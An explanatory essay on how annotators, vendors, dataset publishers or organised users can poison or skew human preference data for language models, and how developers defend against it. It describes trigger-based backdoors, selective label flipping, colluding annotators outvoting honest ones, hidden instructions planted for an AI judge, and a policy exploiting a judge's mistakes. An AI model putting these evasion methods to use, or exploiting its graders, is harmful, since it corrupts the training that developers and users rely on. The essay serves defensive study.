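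Rankings can still affect which model the public gets. Singh and colleagues counted 27 private versions that Meta tested on Arena before it released Llama 4. Arena tells voters that their feedback can influence which models move forward. If a company releases whichever finished version scores highest, false votes could change which one it releases, even if nobody trains a model on those votes.

### Judging users by which model they prefer

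A company that wants to train on users' choices needs some way to tell who is paying attention. Cai and Li propose that, in comparison mode, one answer should come from a stronger model and the other from a weaker one. Attentive users will pick the stronger model's answer more often, while people who click at random will pick it half the time. If μ is the share of comparisons that careful people would award to the stronger model, a user picks it with probability

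½ + η × (μ − ½)

where η, the user's attentiveness, is again the share of comparisons that the person considers properly. With μ at 0.74, a fully attentive user should choose the stronger model in about 37 of 50 comparisons and a guesser in about 25. An algorithm estimates how attentiveness varies across all users, then uses each person's record to estimate theirs. It doesn't need to read the prompts or the answers.

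Cai and Li tested this on 400 simulated users who made 50 choices each. Attentive choices were made using a reward model, and the rest were random. They trained a model with DPO either on all the labels or only on those from the 80% of users who seemed most attentive. Filtering raised the trained model's win rate against the original by one to six percentage points in all four main tests, even though it left less data to train on.

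How well the filter works depends on the difference in quality between the two models. When both answers came from the same model, the filter made no difference to the win rate, because attentive users and guessers looked alike. When one model was so much better that it won 98% of comparisons, guessers were easy to spot, but the labels were less useful for training. The method also requires showing users an answer from a weaker model, which a company may not want to do often.

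The main experiments assume that every user would prefer the stronger model equally often, which may not be true of real users. Someone who mostly asks easy questions may find the weaker model just as good and so look inattentive. Cai and Li suggest grouping similar users or taking the prompts into account. Either would take more data, and a person who only occasionally sees two answers may need a long time to reach 50 comparisons.

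The method screens for carelessness, so it can miss a dishonest user who pays attention. Someone who judges 45 comparisons carefully and deliberately picks the wrong answer in another five would, on average, choose the stronger model 69% of the time instead of 74%. Chance alone commonly moves that figure by about six points over 50 comparisons, so the filter would probably keep this user's labels, including the five false ones.

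## What if annotators exaggerate to pull the model their way?

Some annotators may give false labels to get a model that suits them better. For example, someone who likes warm answers and suspects that most other annotators prefer blunt ones could claim to like warmth more than they do. Unlike a saboteur, this person is exaggerating a real preference.

### The mean and the median

Suppose five people rate how warm a chatbot should be from 0 to 10, and their honest ratings are 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7. If the developer takes the mean, the result is 5. If the person who wants 7 reports 10 instead, the mean rises to 28 / 5 = 5.6, which is closer to what they want.

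If the developer takes the median, the middle rating, the result stays at 5. The last person can move it only by reporting less than 5, and that would move it further from what they want. A rule is strategyproof if nobody can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. The median is strategyproof here if each person only wants the result to be as close as possible to their true rating.

When the developer uses the mean, everyone but the middle person has a reason to exaggerate. If the two who want less warmth report 0 and the two who want more report 10, the mean is still 5, so nobody gains, and the developer can no longer tell who wanted a 3 and who wanted a 4. But anyone who stays honest while the others exaggerate loses out. If the last person honestly reports 7, the mean falls to 4.4, further from what they want.

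The median doesn't stop people from voting more than once. If the last person has three accounts and honestly reports 7 from each, the median rises to 6. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) note in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* that this matters for online votes.

### Exaggerating without a scale

Most preference labels record only which answer is better, so an annotator can exaggerate only across many comparisons. Under the Bradley-Terry model, someone with a mild preference for warm answers might pick them 60% of the time. If they always pick the warm answer, their preference looks much stronger.

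Annotators can also lie about comparisons that don't include their favourite. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove that a reward model trained on many people's comparisons ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often people prefer it to the others. The proof assumes unlimited data, with every pair of answers equally common, and a reward model that can give any answer any score.

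Borda count is known to reward misreporting. Suppose five annotators each compare three answers in pairs. Three like A best, then B, then C, and the other two like B best, then A, then C.

| Answer | Wins with honest labels | Wins if the two mark C above A |
|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 6 |
| B | 7 | 7 |
| C | 0 | 2 |

The two annotators get their favourite to the top with two false labels out of 15, and neither label is about B. Min and colleagues' vote rigging on Chatbot Arena similarly used votes on other models to raise the target.

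Whether exaggerating helps an annotator depends on how the model uses the scores. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) studies a model that picks between two answers at random, roughly in proportion to the labels. If honest annotators always choose the answer they prefer, and the model is given the same comparisons in use as in training, nobody gains by lying. An annotator who prefers A to C but marks C above A would make the model choose C over A more often and get no benefit from it.

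RLHF usually pushes the policy further towards high-scoring answers. In the earlier example, it turned a 73% preference into a 98% one. This makes the order of the scores matter a lot, so the two false labels could be worthwhile.

### The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem

A better voting rule can't remove the problem entirely. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved this in the 1970s for rules that take each voter's ranking of the options and pick one winner without using chance. If voters may hold any ranking and at least three options can win, either one particular voter always gets their first choice, or somebody can sometimes gain by misreporting their ranking.

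With only two options, majority voting gives nobody a reason to lie, so a developer could safely ask several people about one comparison and take the majority answer, if it were the only decision at stake. A reason to lie can arise when training combines many comparisons to rank many answers. Taking the median avoids the theorem because the method applies only where preferences have a simple shape, in which someone whose ideal is 7, for example, can't prefer 3 to 6.

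Conitzer and colleagues conclude that developers can't take feedback at face value. People may find it harder to manipulate a vote if they don't know what others prefer or how the developer will combine the reports. But developers often can't ensure that people lack this information, and Conitzer and colleagues compare relying on their ignorance to relying on secrecy for computer security. The theorem doesn't show how often people could manipulate the result or how much they could gain by doing so.

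### What it costs to rule out lying

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, by Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), is the most direct study of this problem in RLHF. In their model, each annotator gives personal weights to an answer's features, such as warmth and detail, and values the answer by their weighted sum. Annotators label a fixed set of comparisons, choosing answers according to the Bradley-Terry formula. Dishonest annotators do the same with false weights. All annotators care about what the final policy does, and the developer wants the policy with the highest average reward across annotators.

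Kleine Buening and colleagues first show that existing methods aren't strategyproof, including MaxMin-RLHF, which is designed to do as well as possible for whoever is worst off. Suppose it must choose between two answers. Answer X scores ½ for detail and ½ for warmth, while answer Y scores ¾ for detail and 0 for warmth. Annotator 1 cares only about detail. Annotator 2 cares about both features equally, each half as much as annotator 1 cares about detail. Annotator 1 then pretends to dislike warmth as strongly as they like detail.

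| Answer | Annotator 1's true reward | Annotator 1's reported reward | Annotator 2's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | ½ | 0 | ½ |
| Y | ¾ | ¾ | ⅜ |

The method is supposed to protect the worst-off person. With honest reports, that person gets ½ from X and ⅜ from Y, so the method picks X. After the lie, X seems to give annotator 1 nothing, so the method picks Y. Annotator 1's return rises from ½ to ¾, while annotator 2's falls from ½ to ⅜, which is less than anyone got before the lie.

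This lie would be hard to see in the labels. By the Bradley-Terry formula, annotator 1 would honestly choose Y over X 56% of the time. With the false weights, they choose it 68% of the time. (The example assumes enough data to estimate everyone's weights exactly, and it ignores the penalty for drifting from the starting model.)

Methods that maximise the average reward can fail more badly. In another of the paper's examples, a worst case, one annotator claims to care as much as the model allows about a feature that nobody, including them, values. The answer with this feature also contains a little of something they do want. Everyone else has only mild preferences, so the false claim outweighs all of theirs combined. The policy switches from an answer that suits the others to one that is worth almost nothing to anyone, and the annotator who lied barely benefits.

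Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k annotators, a strategyproof method, meaning one where no annotator can gain by misreporting their preferences, may achieve as little as 1/k of the best possible average reward. Their proof uses an extension of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem to rules that involve chance. According to this extension, a strategyproof rule must follow one annotator's wishes, choose between two options fixed in advance, or pick at random among rules of these two kinds.

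Suppose ten annotators each have a different favourite answer, worth 1 to that annotator and almost nothing to the others. They also share a second choice that is worth nearly 1 to everyone, so it has the highest total value, about 10. But a rule that follows one annotator, even one chosen at random, picks that person's favourite, which has a total value of about 1. If there are many possible answers, a rule that considers only two of them is unlikely to include the shared choice.

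Results seem to be better with real preferences. Wojtowicz and colleagues calculated how much welfare is lost under a "random dictatorship", which settles each question as a randomly drawn annotator would. Nobody gains by lying, because a person's report counts only when the rule draws that person. On 2,387 annotators' preferences over language models' answers, the rule lost 26.0% of the best achievable welfare, measured as the improvement over choosing answers at random. The loss was 15.7% on choices about who should receive a kidney and 41.8% on trolley problems, where majorities were narrower.

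These figures apply to one strategyproof rule, and another might do better. They also depend on preferences that Wojtowicz and colleagues estimated from people's choices, assuming those choices were honest. Even so, a quarter of the benefit is a lot to give up if few people would have lied.

### A median for annotators' preferences

Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a compromise that allows small gains from lying in return for better results. Their method estimates each annotator's weights separately, with a margin of error, and takes the median weight for each feature. It then picks the policy with the best worst-case result across all the sets of medians that the margins allow.

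The median makes exaggeration mostly harmless. If five annotators give warmth weights of −2, −1, 1, 2 and 3, the median is 1, and the policy becomes as warm as it can. Changing the 3 to 300 makes no difference. Someone who wants less warmth gains nothing by claiming to want more. Lying can still help an annotator a little, because errors in the estimates can push a median across zero.

The gain from lying is, with high probability, at most about

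constant × κ × √(d / n)

where d is the number of features, n is the number of labels per annotator, and κ is smaller when those labels cover a wide range of possible behaviour. Four times as many labels would halve this limit. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the shortfall from the best possible average reward is at most

√(d / k) + κ* × k × √(d / n)

where κ* measures how well the labels cover the best policy. The first term shrinks as the number of annotators, k, grows, but the second one rises. If a developer doubled the number of annotators, each would have to provide four times as many labels to keep the second term the same, or eight times as many labels in total. This may overstate the need, since the formula is only an upper limit.

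The guarantee requires the developer to know the features, be able to add up their values, and know which annotator gave each label. The policy must also be able to adjust each feature without affecting the others, which is unlikely for language models because, for example, a more detailed answer is usually longer. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove their results mathematically and report no experiments, so it isn't clear how the method would perform on a real model.

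The median also ignores strong feelings that are honest. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on university applications. Most users are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American grant for students from poorer families, but a minority badly need to know about it. Suppose 80% of students give this information a weight of −0.1 and 20% give it 2. The average is 0.32, so the chatbot should mention the grant, but it won't if it follows the median, which is −0.1.

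Adding more students wouldn't help. The guarantee that the method approaches the best policy depends on the median and average weights converging as the number of annotators grows. They converge when opinions are spread evenly around the average, but not when a minority cares much more than everyone else. A developer who wants to help that minority has to believe what people say about how strongly they feel, which gives others a reason to exaggerate.

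### Who has the influence, and a reason to use it

A paid annotator usually has little influence over the model and little stake in how it behaves. If 10,000 people contribute equally to a project and the developer averages their ratings, one person who reports 10 instead of 7 moves the result by 0.0003 points. Many annotators don't know whose model they are training and may never use it. They also risk losing their job or a bonus if their labels differ too much from other people's. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes annotators as strategic once they understand how the developer combines their labels, but few are likely to know how that is done.

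Many may not even have a preference to exaggerate, if Ghafouri and colleagues are right about how often people answer without one.

Each annotator has more influence in a smaller workforce. Someone with about 4% of the weight, like Anthropic's busiest workers in 2022, could move the mean in this example by 0.12 points. But nothing suggests that those workers had much stake in how the assistant turned out.

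A panel chosen to represent the public is more exposed to exaggeration. Conitzer and colleagues suggest that developers could select people the way governments select citizens' assemblies, or let the people affected elect representatives. Members of such a panel would have authority over the model, in Coyne's sense, and would know that their answers counted. They would probably also know how the developer combined their answers, since a public body would have trouble defending a secret rule. On a panel of 100, one exaggerator moves the mean by 0.03 points, but a group of 20 moves it by 0.6, as much as the one exaggerator among five in the opening example.

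Organised groups could also try to influence a chatbot through its users' ratings. A political campaign might ask its supporters to give a thumbs-down to every balanced answer about its cause, including those they thought were fairly good. The supporters care about the outcome, and together they may submit enough ratings to influence the model on a subject that few other people rate. The campaign could also recruit more people who agree with it. A strategyproof rule doesn't prevent this if the recruits rate honestly, because it only removes the benefit of lying.

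There seems to be no field evidence that annotators have exaggerated their preferences to steer a language model. On this question, Kleine Buening and colleagues and Siththaranjan and colleagues offer theory, while Wojtowicz and colleagues treat the choices in their data as honest. The contractor who told 404 Media about picking the worst answers wanted to sabotage the model rather than pull it toward their own preferences.

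Exaggeration would be hard to detect even if it were common. An annotator who overstates a preference gives the same labels as one who honestly holds a stronger preference. The exaggerator's answers may also be unusually consistent, so a filter for inconsistent annotators would tend to keep them. An experiment could test for exaggeration by telling some annotators that their labels will shape a model they are going to use, telling others that the labels are only for research, and comparing how extreme the two groups' choices are.

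## Which defences work, and against whom?

A saboteur, an exaggerator and a careless annotator can all give the same false label, so a developer seldom knows whom it is defending against. It can add defences when it recruits annotators, assigns tasks, receives labels and trains the model, or it can stop collecting preferences from people altogether.

### Checking who the annotators are

Identity checks make it harder for one person to run many accounts and for people the vendor has banned to return. This matters for attacks that need a certain share of the data. To supply 5% of the labels on a 10,000-person project, an attacker would have to find 500 people willing to lend their faces and documents.

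An identity check at sign-up shows only who opened the account. AlgorithmWatch found a WhatsApp group whose organiser claimed to have Outlier accounts that were verified, based in the United States, Canada and the Philippines, and "ready to task". A vendor can make this trade in accounts harder by repeating the check, because the account holder then has to be available each time, but a holder who gets a share of the earnings has good reason to be available.

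Vetting for skill makes accounts harder to replace. Mercor claims to accept only 1% to 2% of applicants, according to bianet. If that is true, an attacker with an average chance of acceptance would need about 50 to 100 applications to get one new account. But interviews and passports don't show whether someone intends to lie, and bonuses for golden questions don't stop a liar who answers those questions honestly.

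### What the checks cost workers

The privacy group noyb filed five complaints against Scale AI over Outlier on 27 October 2026, two in Austria and one each in France, Italy and the Netherlands. noyb's *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers* (2026) reports that the platform has over 900,000 freelancers. Each complaint concerns one worker (Rijo, 2026, *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers*), and all five object to trackers on workers' devices, biometric identity checks and unanswered requests for personal data. No regulator has ruled on the complaints. Scale has no main base in the EU, so no single authority will lead the cases.

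The complaints describe up to 19 trackers, some of which recorded keystrokes and mouse movements every few seconds, according to The Straits Times' *Privacy group files complaints against Scale AI over alleged worker surveillance*. DiPLab, a research group in Paris, found that someone could turn the resulting file into a video of the whole work session. Workers also had to send identity documents and videos of their faces to the company Persona, and the complaints say Outlier repeated these checks without explanation. Four workers asked for copies of their data between December 2025 and May 2026 and got no answer.

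Scale AI says the claims that it illegally surveils workers are unfounded. It says it uses standard tools, with workers' consent, to verify identities, prevent fraud, protect confidential information and pay people accurately (The Straits Times, *Scale AI rejects claims it illegally surveils AI-training workers*).

Face checks have a much better security case than advertising trackers because they address a real trade in accounts. It is hard to see how advertising trackers would catch a false label, and a vendor could probably drop them without making its labels less secure. noyb alleges that trackers from TikTok, LinkedIn and Facebook received workers' contact details and data useful for advertising, according to The Standard's *Data rights group takes aim at AI platform Scale*. Sending such data doesn't prove that anyone used it for advertising, as volny.centrum.cz's *Trénují umělou inteligenci,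 ale někdo sleduje i je* (2026) points out.

Keystroke records helped Veselovsky and colleagues recognise summaries that workers had copied from a chatbot, and mouse movements might show that someone clicked before they could have read both answers. But a saboteur who reads both answers carefully and then picks the worse one leaves the same record as an honest annotator.

Outlier also monitors screens on some projects. According to volny.centrum.cz, its terms from August 2026 provide for a screenshot about once a minute and sometimes video, and warn that these may capture private messages or information about other people. Scale says that workers opt in and start the tool themselves, though those who refuse presumably can't join these projects. in.gr's *Κατάσκοποι στις ζωές των άλλων* (2026), which summarises a Guardian investigation, reports that Scale says its screenshot software, Hubstaff,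 is for calculating pay, not surveillance. An annotator can still consult a chatbot on their phone without it appearing in a screenshot.

Many workers can't easily refuse these conditions. La Nación's *Cómo es trabajar de entrenar y evaluar a una IA* describes a DiPLab study of 35 Europeans who worked for Outlier. They earned an average of €1,214 a month from Outlier, and many got 70% to 100% of their income there. Workers also told DiPLab about bonuses of $100 to $200 for finishing 200 tasks in 24 hours, or one every seven minutes without sleep. Such bonuses encourage the careless work that the vendor's monitoring is partly meant to catch.

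### Dividing up the work

A developer can make attacks harder without collecting any personal data by limiting what each annotator controls. Rando and Tramèr's attack needs someone who both writes a prompt with a trigger and labels the answers to it. If 5% of the accounts belong to attackers, and the platform assigns the writing and the labelling to different people at random, an attacker will label another attacker's prompt on only

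0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%

of comparisons. To control both parts of 5% of the data, they would need about 22% of the accounts. Honest annotators would also label most of the prompts with the trigger and choose the safer answer, which would teach the model to ignore the trigger.

Pathmanathan and colleagues likewise recommend that developers check prompts for tampering, because their attack needed 25% of the data when it left the prompts unchanged. However, separating prompt writing from annotation doesn't help against attacks triggered by a common word, since honest people will use that word in their prompts. It also lowers quality, because the annotator has to guess what the writer wanted.

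Some projects still have the same person write prompts and judge the answers. A Spanish mathematician who works for Outlier told La Nación that he often gets a topic, writes a prompt about it, and chooses the better of two answers. At least one of the answers must contain an error. The topic limits him somewhat, but he still decides what the prompt says.

Outlier's general instructions also ask annotators to justify their choice in writing. This makes lying more work and gives reviewers something to read. But an annotator can have a chatbot write the justification, and people in Wu's experiment sincerely justified answers they hadn't chosen.

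Developers can also cap the number of labels each person gives. With a cap of 1%, supplying 5% of Anthropic's 2022 data would have taken at least five people instead of two. But a cap means the developer gets less work from its best annotators and has to find and train more people. It also depends on identity checks, because someone with five accounts can give five times as many labels.

A cap on each person's share of all labels doesn't fully protect rare subjects. In the earlier example, a subject had 1,000 of the 100,000 comparisons, and flipping 230 labels produced a tie on it. A 1% cap allows each person 1,000 labels, which is more than enough to do this. The developer has to limit each person's share of every subject it cares about, which means sorting the comparisons by subject before assigning them.

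### Several labels per comparison

A developer can ask three people about each comparison and take the majority answer. If 5% of annotators are malicious and the platform draws all three independently, the probability that at least two of them are malicious is

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.7%

With five annotators, the probability that at least three are malicious is about 0.1%. These figures make voting look like a very strong defence, but they assume that honest annotators never make mistakes. A lone attacker on a panel of three can also win if one of the other two picks the worse answer. If honest annotators choose the better answer 84% of the time, which is consistent with the 73% agreement rate in OpenAI's early projects, this happens on

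1 − 0.84² = 29%

of the panels with one attacker. The table shows how much the attackers raise the share of wrong results if they always vote for the worse answer.

| Honest annotators choose the better answer | One label | Majority of three | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% of the time | 5.0 points | 1.0 point | 0.2 points |
| 84% of the time | 4.2 points | 3.7 points | 2.8 points |

Three votes remove about four-fifths of the damage on clear comparisons but only about an eighth on ordinary, noisy ones, where they also correct many honest mistakes. Voting should therefore work well against someone who marks dangerous instructions as better than a refusal, but much less well against someone who slightly favours long answers or a certain product, since honest people often disagree about such comparisons.

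The platform also has to assign comparisons at random. Suppose a group holds 5% of the votes, and its members can choose their own tasks and find one another. If they put two members on each three-person panel they target, they can control 7.5% of comparisons. That is about ten times the share they would control under random assignment, and more than the 5% they would control if each comparison got only one label. Contractors on Project Lily choose tasks from a dashboard, though it isn't clear whether several of them can label the same task.

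Even under random assignment, colluding annotators who compare notes can choose to lie only when two of them are on the same panel. They then outvote the honest annotator on every comparison where they lie, which makes the honest annotator seem unreliable.

Getting three labels per comparison instead of one triples the cost of labelling, or leaves the developer with a third as many comparisons for the same money. The developer can instead pay for extra labels only on the comparisons where a false label would do the most harm. If safety questions make up 5% of the data, getting three labels for each of them adds 10% to the total number of labels.

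Majority voting also exaggerates agreement about taste. If 73% of people prefer warm answers, a majority of three randomly chosen raters will prefer them 82% of the time. A developer that wants to know how people differ should keep the individual votes.

### Weighting annotators by reliability

A simple majority gives everyone the same influence. In 1979, the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a way to give reliable people more, which they designed for cases where clinicians record conflicting information about the same patient. Applied to preference labels, it works in four steps:

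- take the majority answer to each comparison as a first guess at the truth;
- estimate how often each annotator agrees with these guesses;
- use these estimates to weight the votes and guess the answers again;
- repeat the last two steps until the results stop changing.

In a simple version with two options, an annotator who is right with probability p gets a weight of

log(p / (1 − p))

Someone who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20 and someone who is right 60% of the time gets 0.41, so one careful person can outvote five poor ones. Random guessers get zero. A saboteur who is right only 20% of the time gets −1.39, so the method counts their votes in reverse and their constant lying helps the developer.

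This method does not stop annotators who lie only on selected subjects. If an annotator is normally right 84% of the time but flips every label on a subject that makes up 1% of their work, their accuracy falls to 83.3% and their weight only from 1.66 to 1.61. They keep nearly all their influence on the subject they are attacking. A group that usually outvotes honest people can do more damage, because the method will rate the honest people as unreliable.

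It can also treat unusual tastes as errors. Someone who picks the blunt answer on nine out of ten comparisons where most people prefer the warm one gets a weight of −2.20. Their honest vote for a blunt answer then counts as strong evidence that the warm one is better. Like paying people to agree, this defeats the purpose if the developer wants to know what different people prefer. (The median that Kleine Buening and colleagues propose limits exaggeration without reversing anyone's preference.)

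Dawid and Skene's method also needs several people to label the same comparisons, so it can't be used on most of the data from the early OpenAI and Anthropic projects.

### Looking for suspicious data

An outlier filter removes comparisons that seem unusual before training. Pathmanathan and colleagues tested three kinds on models of about 7 billion parameters, with 5% of the data poisoned. They took the ideas from work on image classifiers, where poisoned examples often differ noticeably from clean ones.

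One defence tries to identify poisoned examples from how the model represents them internally. In image classifiers, the trigger tends to separate poisoned examples from the rest, but the researchers found no such separation in their language models, even when the backdoor worked. Another defence groups examples by how they would change the model during training. The only groups made up mostly of poisoned examples contained one to five comparisons each, so removing them would have made almost no difference.

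The remaining filter removes the 10% of examples with the highest loss, meaning those the model fits worst. It missed most of the poisoned data, perhaps because the model had already learned the link between the trigger and the harmful answer. Removing the examples with the lowest loss instead caught about 60% of the poisoned comparisons when the attacker had chosen the comparisons that would most affect the model, but it did badly against random poisoning.

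Even catching 60% of the poisoned data may not be enough. If that filter removed a tenth of all the data, the poisoning rate would fall only from 5% to 2.2%, and most of the removed data would be honest. In one of the tests, a rate of 0.5% was enough for a strong effect when the comparisons were well chosen. These results don't rule out better filters, but they suggest that developers can't simply borrow one from image recognition.

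### Checking what arrives

Screening annotators, dividing up their work and collecting extra votes don't help if someone at a vendor changes the labels before delivery. A developer can check for this by sending some comparisons to a second vendor or having its own researchers label them again.

If honest people agree 73% of the time and the vendor has flipped 5% of labels at random, agreement falls to 70.7%. The developer needs about 1,500 comparisons with a second label before this drop equals two standard errors. As with individual annotators, sorting the results by subject makes targeted flips easier to find. If a subject makes up 1% of the data, a random sample of 1,500 will include about 15 comparisons on it. The second label would match the vendor's on about 11 of these if the vendor's labels were honest, but on about four if they had all been reversed.

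Tampering with training software takes less work to detect than tampering with a public dataset. The developer can use a separate program to compare the labels the software uses with those in the original file, which will reveal any swapped pair. A public dataset has no trusted original, so the developer has to label a sample again. Relabelling may miss Baumgärtner and colleagues' attack, in which the planted answers resemble good ones, because an honest person might prefer them too.

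### Training on labels that may be false

A developer can also change the training method so that false labels do less harm. Suppose it knows that a share e of labels flips at random. For each comparison, it can replace the ordinary loss with

[(1 − e) × loss(recorded label) − e × loss(reversed label)] / (1 − 2e)

On average, the corrected loss equals the loss that the true labels would have given. In the earlier example, randomly flipping 20% of the labels made an 80% preference look like 68%, and the corrected loss recovers the 80%. Chowdhury and colleagues applied this correction to DPO in 2024.

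The correction can make the effect of a targeted attack worse. Suppose 1% of all labels are false, including every label on one subject where 73% of people prefer the warm answer. The recorded preference for warmth on that subject is then 27%, and correcting for 1% random flips lowers it to 26.5%, slightly further from the true figure. Yang, Xu and Lai point out in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) that most earlier work on robust preference training concerns random errors or changes in what people prefer.

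Theoretical work on corruption-robust RLHF does cover attackers. Mandal and colleagues (2024), for example, assume that an attacker has corrupted at most a known share of the data. Their method estimates a set of plausible reward models and chooses a policy that does well even under the least favourable of them. With such a cautious policy, the developer may have to give up some improvement that the honest labels support.

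Yang and colleagues propose a defence for DPO. It builds on their earlier finding about attacks, that flipping a label changes the training signal by a fixed amount. This amount is

β × (size of the difference between the two answers' features)

and it doesn't depend on which answer won, so the developer can calculate it for every comparison without knowing which labels are false. The developer then sets K, the largest number of flips it wants to guard against, and removes the K comparisons on which a flip would have the most effect. A softer version keeps them all but gives the riskiest ones less weight. Neither tries to find the false labels.

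Suppose there are 10,000 comparisons and K is 500. A flip would change the total training signal by 1 on each of the 500 riskiest comparisons and by 0.4 on each of the others. Without the defence, 500 flips can move the average signal by up to

500 × 1 / 10,000 = 0.05

With the riskiest comparisons gone, they can move it by at most

500 × 0.4 / 9,500 = 0.021

But the developer has also thrown away 500 comparisons, most of which may have been honest. Yang and colleagues prove that this loss shifts the average signal by at most

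(500 × 0.4 + 500 × 1) / 10,000 = 0.07

The two limits add up to 0.091, which is more than the 0.05 for doing nothing, so the general guarantee doesn't show that the defence helps. The real loss can be much smaller than 0.07, particularly if the other comparisons teach the model the same thing. Yang and colleagues say that their guarantee doesn't rank the methods or predict which will do best against a given attack.

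In experiments on three public datasets, removing comparisons helped most when the attacker had flipped the riskiest ones. A softer version of this defence kept more of the honest data. Adding a penalty on large changes to the model limited the attack, but also pulled the model away from what it would have learned from honest labels.

The theory assumes a simple policy that learns only how to weight fixed features and stays close to its starting point during training. Preliminary tests also covered small, more complex policies. The developer has to guess K, the number of flips the guarantee covers. If the guess is too low, an attacker can make more than K flips, and if it is too high, the developer discards useful data.

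The guarantee is also weakest on rare subjects, where an attacker needs the fewest false labels. How far the model can move depends on how tightly the remaining comparisons constrain each feature. If only one comparison in a thousand involves a feature, they may constrain it about a thousand times less than if all of them did.

Some simpler defences involve changing how the model is trained. Pathmanathan and colleagues found that poisoning generally had more effect when the model made more passes through the data and when β was lower, which lets the model drift further from its starting point. Fewer passes and a higher β should therefore help, though they also reduce what the model learns from honest labels. They don't stop larger attacks. When the researchers poisoned a carefully chosen 4% of the data, Llama 2 scored 4.18 out of 5 for harmfulness after only two passes. In RLHF with a reward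 model, training the policy on prompts separate from the preference data may also keep an annotator's trigger out of the policy's training.

### Asking a model instead

A model that gives AI feedback usually follows written instructions. In Constitutional AI, a well-known version that Anthropic described in 2022, people still gave the labels for helpfulness, while a model compared answers for harmlessness using a list of principles.

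Replacing human annotators with a model removes dishonest annotators, the trade in accounts and most of the surveillance. It also costs much less per label. But it replaces many different judges with one, so an attacker can control every label by changing only that model or its instructions. Controlling most of the labels from a large workforce takes thousands of people.

Asking the same model three times doesn't give the protection of asking three independent people. If a model has a flaw that affects 5% of comparisons, it will probably make the same mistake each time, so the majority vote will still be wrong on about 5% of comparisons. If three people made independent errors at that rate, the majority would be wrong on about 0.7%. Using several models may not help much if they share faults, which would fit the high agreement in *TaP*. A model used as a judge may also have learned from human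 labels, in which case it can pass on any poisoning in them.

The policy can also learn to exploit the judge's mistakes, as it can with a reward model. Someone who publishes a dataset could hide instructions to the judge in an answer. A human annotator would probably ignore such instructions.

### Checking answers automatically

For some tasks, the developer needs no judge, because a program can compare a mathematical answer with the correct one or run code against a set of tests. An attacker then has no preference label to flip, and the reward doesn't depend on whether the answer is warm or flattering.

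This works only where someone can write down what counts as correct. It can't determine whether a warm answer is better than a blunt one, and even code has qualities that a test can miss. A test that checks only whether a program works would reward the insecure code in Hillel and colleagues' experiment.

Attackers can target the answer keys and tests instead. Honest labels on similar comparisons can offset a false preference label, but a wrong answer key may be the only source of reward for its problem, in which case it rewards the wrong answer every time. People often write this material, as contractors did on Katya's first project for Mercor. If a model uses a contractor's list of criteria to grade every answer to a prompt, one bad criterion affects far more than one comparison.

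### How far developers have moved

By 2026, developers had added these methods but still used human preference labels. Liu and colleagues describe post-training data as a mixture of human and AI annotations, and developers use checkable problems separately, alongside RLHF. Amazon went further and commissioned no new human annotation for Rufus-Air.

Anthropic and OpenAI still use people to judge answers, and La Nación describes the same kind of work on Outlier in October 2026. None of these companies has said what share of its labels comes from people, so outsiders can't tell how much an attack on human annotators could still achieve.

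### Defences against each kind of attacker

These defences work best together, because each has weaknesses that another can partly offset. For example, a cap on each person's labels needs identity checks, and voting needs random assignment. The evidence for these defences is mostly arithmetic, theory and small experiments, and none of the studies described here tested a defence against a real saboteur in a paid workforce.

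| Defence | One annotator | Group, or one person with many accounts | Vendor or training software | Dataset publisher | Chatbot users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity checks and vetting | Little help | Makes attacks more expensive | No help | No help | Hard to impose |
| Separate prompt writers and annotators | Strong against secret triggers | Strong while the group is small | No help | No help | Not possible in ordinary chats |
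| Cap on labels per person and subject | Strong | Needs identity checks | No help | No help | Needs identity checks |
| Majority of three, randomly assigned | Strong on clear comparisons, weak on close ones | Same, while the group is small | No help if labels change later | No help | Impractical for private chats |
| Weighting by reliability | Catches constant lying, misses selective lying | Fails if the group outvotes honest people | No help if labels change later | No help | Mainly catches careless users |
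| Outlier filters | Weak in tests | Weak in tests | Weak in tests | Weak in tests | Untested |
| Labelling a sample again, by subject | Strong if the sample covers the subject | Same | Strong for vendors; comparing files catches software | Misses planted answers that look good | Possible, but needs access to chats |
| Robust training methods | Good for random errors, unproven for targeted ones | Same | Same, but useless if the software is malicious | Little help if the publisher writes the answers | Untested |
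| AI feedback | Removes this attacker | Removes this attacker | Tampered software or judge can change every label | Can still plant answers | Removes their influence on labels |
| Checkable rewards | Removes labels, but not human-written tests | Same | Can still change tests or rewards | Can still publish wrong answer keys | Removes their influence where answers are checkable |
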